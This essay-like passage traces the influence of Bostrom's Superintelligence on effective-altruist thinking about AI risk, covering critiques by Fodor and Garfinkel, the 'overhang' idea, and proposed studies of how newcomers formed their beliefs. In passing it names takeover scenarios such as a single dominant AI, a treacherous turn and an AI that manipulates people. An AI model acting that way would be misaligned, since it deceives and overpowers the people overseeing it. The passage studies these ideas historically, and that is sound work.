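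Memories of the period conflict. Garfinkel recalled that around 2017 effective altruists who cared about the long-run future felt strongly that AI was by far the most urgent problem, that it would probably arrive soon, and that it would arrive suddenly. Some even wondered whether students starting doctorates in machine learning would finish in time. He warned that he might be exaggerating and said he was a bit unsure what he himself had believed.

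The participant whom Shah corrected, however, remembered staff at key organisations already saying by the summer of 2017 that other ideas had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". The participant thought Garfinkel had also attended a strategy event that winter, and didn't recall many people there expecting AI to advance suddenly. They said most people they knew had kept roughly the same views since, and that the balance of opinion had shifted because new people arrived. Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

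Both accounts describe the book's picture being replaced, which suggests that it was influential in the first few years after publication. They disagree about when it lost influence and whether individuals changed their minds. Some individuals certainly did change their minds about AI risk in some way. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a speaker told Stanford's effective altruism club that the speaker's own beliefs about it had shifted moderately over the past year, and expected to find many of the talk's claims dumb a year later.

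The assumption that machines would pursue goals lasted longer than other parts of Bostrom's picture. It was still the first step in the usual argument for existential risk, which Grace (2022) set out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* as she had heard it in countless conversations. But the reasons for expecting such machines were now that they would be useful and that training might produce them even if nobody intended it. The argument no longer depended on Bostrom's programmer, who chooses a goal and installs it.

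### Why few people challenged the book's case

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that the published case for an AI accident that could derail civilisation consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, along with a handful of shorter pieces. Very few sceptical experts had gone through it point by point, even though quite a few people were changing careers because of AI. One response, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, agreed that "we have no good critics". Researchers such as Andrew Ng saw no point in answering the arguments in detail because they thought them obviously wrong.

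Garfinkel later suggested why people inside the movement had not filled the gap. Someone who noticed a missing step might assume that better-informed people had already dealt with it, perhaps in a private Google document. Others then saw how widely people accepted the argument and concluded that somebody must have checked it. Lempel, who was interviewing him, compared this to an information cascade, in which each person relies on the apparent confidence of everyone before them.

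Discussions from the time show signs of this. A reader of Adamczewski's essay felt discouraged from commenting because people might already have discussed any objection at length in private. James Fodor had published his five-part critique of *Superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum a few months earlier, in December 2018. One of the first people to reply said they weren't the best person to comment and hoped someone with more expertise would step in.

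In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor mainly objected that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses. When Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could do research, hack computers and manipulate people, the word means all human mental abilities. In the takeoff equation, it means a single quantity that can grow. In the orthogonality thesis, it means only skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thought no single meaning made every step of the argument likely. He reasoned that a machine with every human ability could reflect on the meaning of life, and thought it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would still pursue only paperclips.

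The complaint about the equation is strong because a collection of separate skills might not improve together at any single rate. A commenter answered that a machine could improve several abilities at once, which is possible but has to be shown. The complaint about goals is less convincing because being able to reflect on one's aims does not guarantee better ones. The same commenter noted that some famous intellectuals who understood literature and moral philosophy held terrible moral views.

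Fodor's series is also evidence that people had taken up the book's argument within four years of its publication. He wrote that his version of the argument, including the single agent with a decisive advantage, closely resembled the arguments effective altruists commonly used. His objections seem to have received little attention. On the EA Forum, the first part has a score of 22 and the other four have scores between 3 and 12.

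Other objections came earlier, some of them from members of Grace's reading group as they read the book. By about 2015, Ernest Davis had written a critique and someone had replied to it on the EA Forum. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the whole idea in a talk in October 2016, and a detailed answer appeared on MIRI's site. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (September 2018) called most talk of superintelligence conceptually confused. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong member, told Garfinkel that people on the forum had noticed many of the problems, and linked to four of his own posts. Garfinkel agreed, and had already praised Robin Hanson, Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik for substantial criticism that too few people had read.

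Some people did examine the assumptions, but many who acted on them seem not to have met the best objections. Lempel said that after reading Garfinkel's work he couldn't understand how he had missed some of the problems, even though people had made big life changes because of the book.

Garfinkel also argued that the lack of good rebuttals is only weak evidence for Bostrom's argument. He compared it to Zeno's paradox, a short ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that Zeno's conclusion was false, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could say clearly what was wrong with the argument until about 1900, when the right mathematical concepts were available. Bostrom's argument is longer and uses vaguer concepts, so a flaw in it could be even harder to identify. Holden Karnofsky inferred from the book's reception that experts would have produced a decisive answer if they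 had one. Garfinkel's point weakens that inference, because the experts might have been right to be suspicious but unable to explain why.

### Bostrom's share of the influence

Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument as Bostrom since the 2000s, and Garfinkel rarely separated the two. He said many people he knew had become interested through *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays, or something derived from them. Garfinkel could name the book as his own starting point, but the people he described could have picked up the same assumptions without reading it. Popular introductions make it even harder to tell which assumptions came from the book. *Superintelligence FAQ*, apparently written around 2016, explained the same danger to general readers, as *Wait But Why* had done earlier.

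The book probably mattered more in determining which version of the argument people discussed. Garfinkel concentrated on the book's version because it was the most complete and had influenced so many people. He noted that the book also contained other views of the future, but gave more than 100 pages to one kind of risk. A reader who remembered only the single powerful agent would have remembered what Bostrom spent the most time on, but missed his chapter on worlds with many AIs.

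The same problem affects the idea of an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could make AI improve abruptly once they are used. One example is the project Bostrom describes that buys thousands of times more computing power for its new AI. But *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, traces the idea back at least to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, six years before the book.

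According to this history, fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities later led some safety researchers to argue that they should speed up AI progress, because using up the easy gains early would make later progress slower and less dangerous. The history quotes Christiano defending more investment in AI agents on these grounds. This argument is hard to find in Bostrom's advice to his readers.

The author thinks this reasoning was often an excuse for work that people already wanted to do. That is difficult to prove, and the author joined OpenAI only in 2021, so the account of the field's earliest years is not first-hand. But the quotations show that the assumption could support opposite choices, so a newcomer's fear of a sudden jump would not be enough to predict whether they studied abstract mathematics at MIRI or trained larger language models.

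The author also says that events have vindicated Christiano, who expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky first predicted. This seems right about the approach to human-level AI, because systems have improved in public view for years and companies already use them widely, which counts against the brain in a box. It is still unclear how quickly a system would improve after reaching human level, and the author notes that several researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that software alone could drive very rapid progress. Newcomers who took both ideas from Bostrom in 2014 may have been wrong to expect a brain in a box but could still be right to expect rapid improvement after human level.

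### Comparing earlier and later entrants

No study seems to have compared the starting beliefs of people who entered AI safety through *Superintelligence* with those of people who entered after ChatGPT, through courses or machine learning. Even research on experts' current beliefs is recent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* claimed in 2025 to be the first systematic study of patterns in experts' beliefs about existential risk.

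Rather than simply comparing the two groups, it would be better to compare people who entered the field in the same year, some through the book and others through Yudkowsky or a university course. Someone who entered in 2024 had used a capable language model and someone who entered in 2015 had not, so they might expect different things from AI whatever they had read. Researchers would also need to include people who left the field, and to ask separately how likely people thought a sudden jump in AI capability was, whether they expected one dominant agent, and what objections they had heard before they committed themselves.

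A study of the early years would have trouble finding enough people. Suppose that 60% of the book's readers and 40% of other entrants had expected a single dominant agent. The study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that probably fewer than 100 people in the world worked on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

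To test the book's effect on new readers, the organisers of an introductory course could randomly assign half of their applicants to read Bostrom's chapters on goals and the treacherous turn, and the other half to read an introduction based on current machine learning. They would ask both groups about the same assumptions before the reading, just after it and a year later, and record which research problems people chose. This would show whether readers still take these assumptions from the book, but today's applicants already know what AI systems can do, so the result might not apply to readers in 2014.

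For those readers, the best evidence would be what they wrote before they knew how the field would develop. Applications for jobs, grants and workshops between 2014 and 2017 probably often asked why the applicant cared about AI risk. If organisations kept these applications and the applicants agreed, researchers could check which assumptions each person stated, which texts they cited and whether they mentioned objections. They could then compare the answers with what the same people went on to study.
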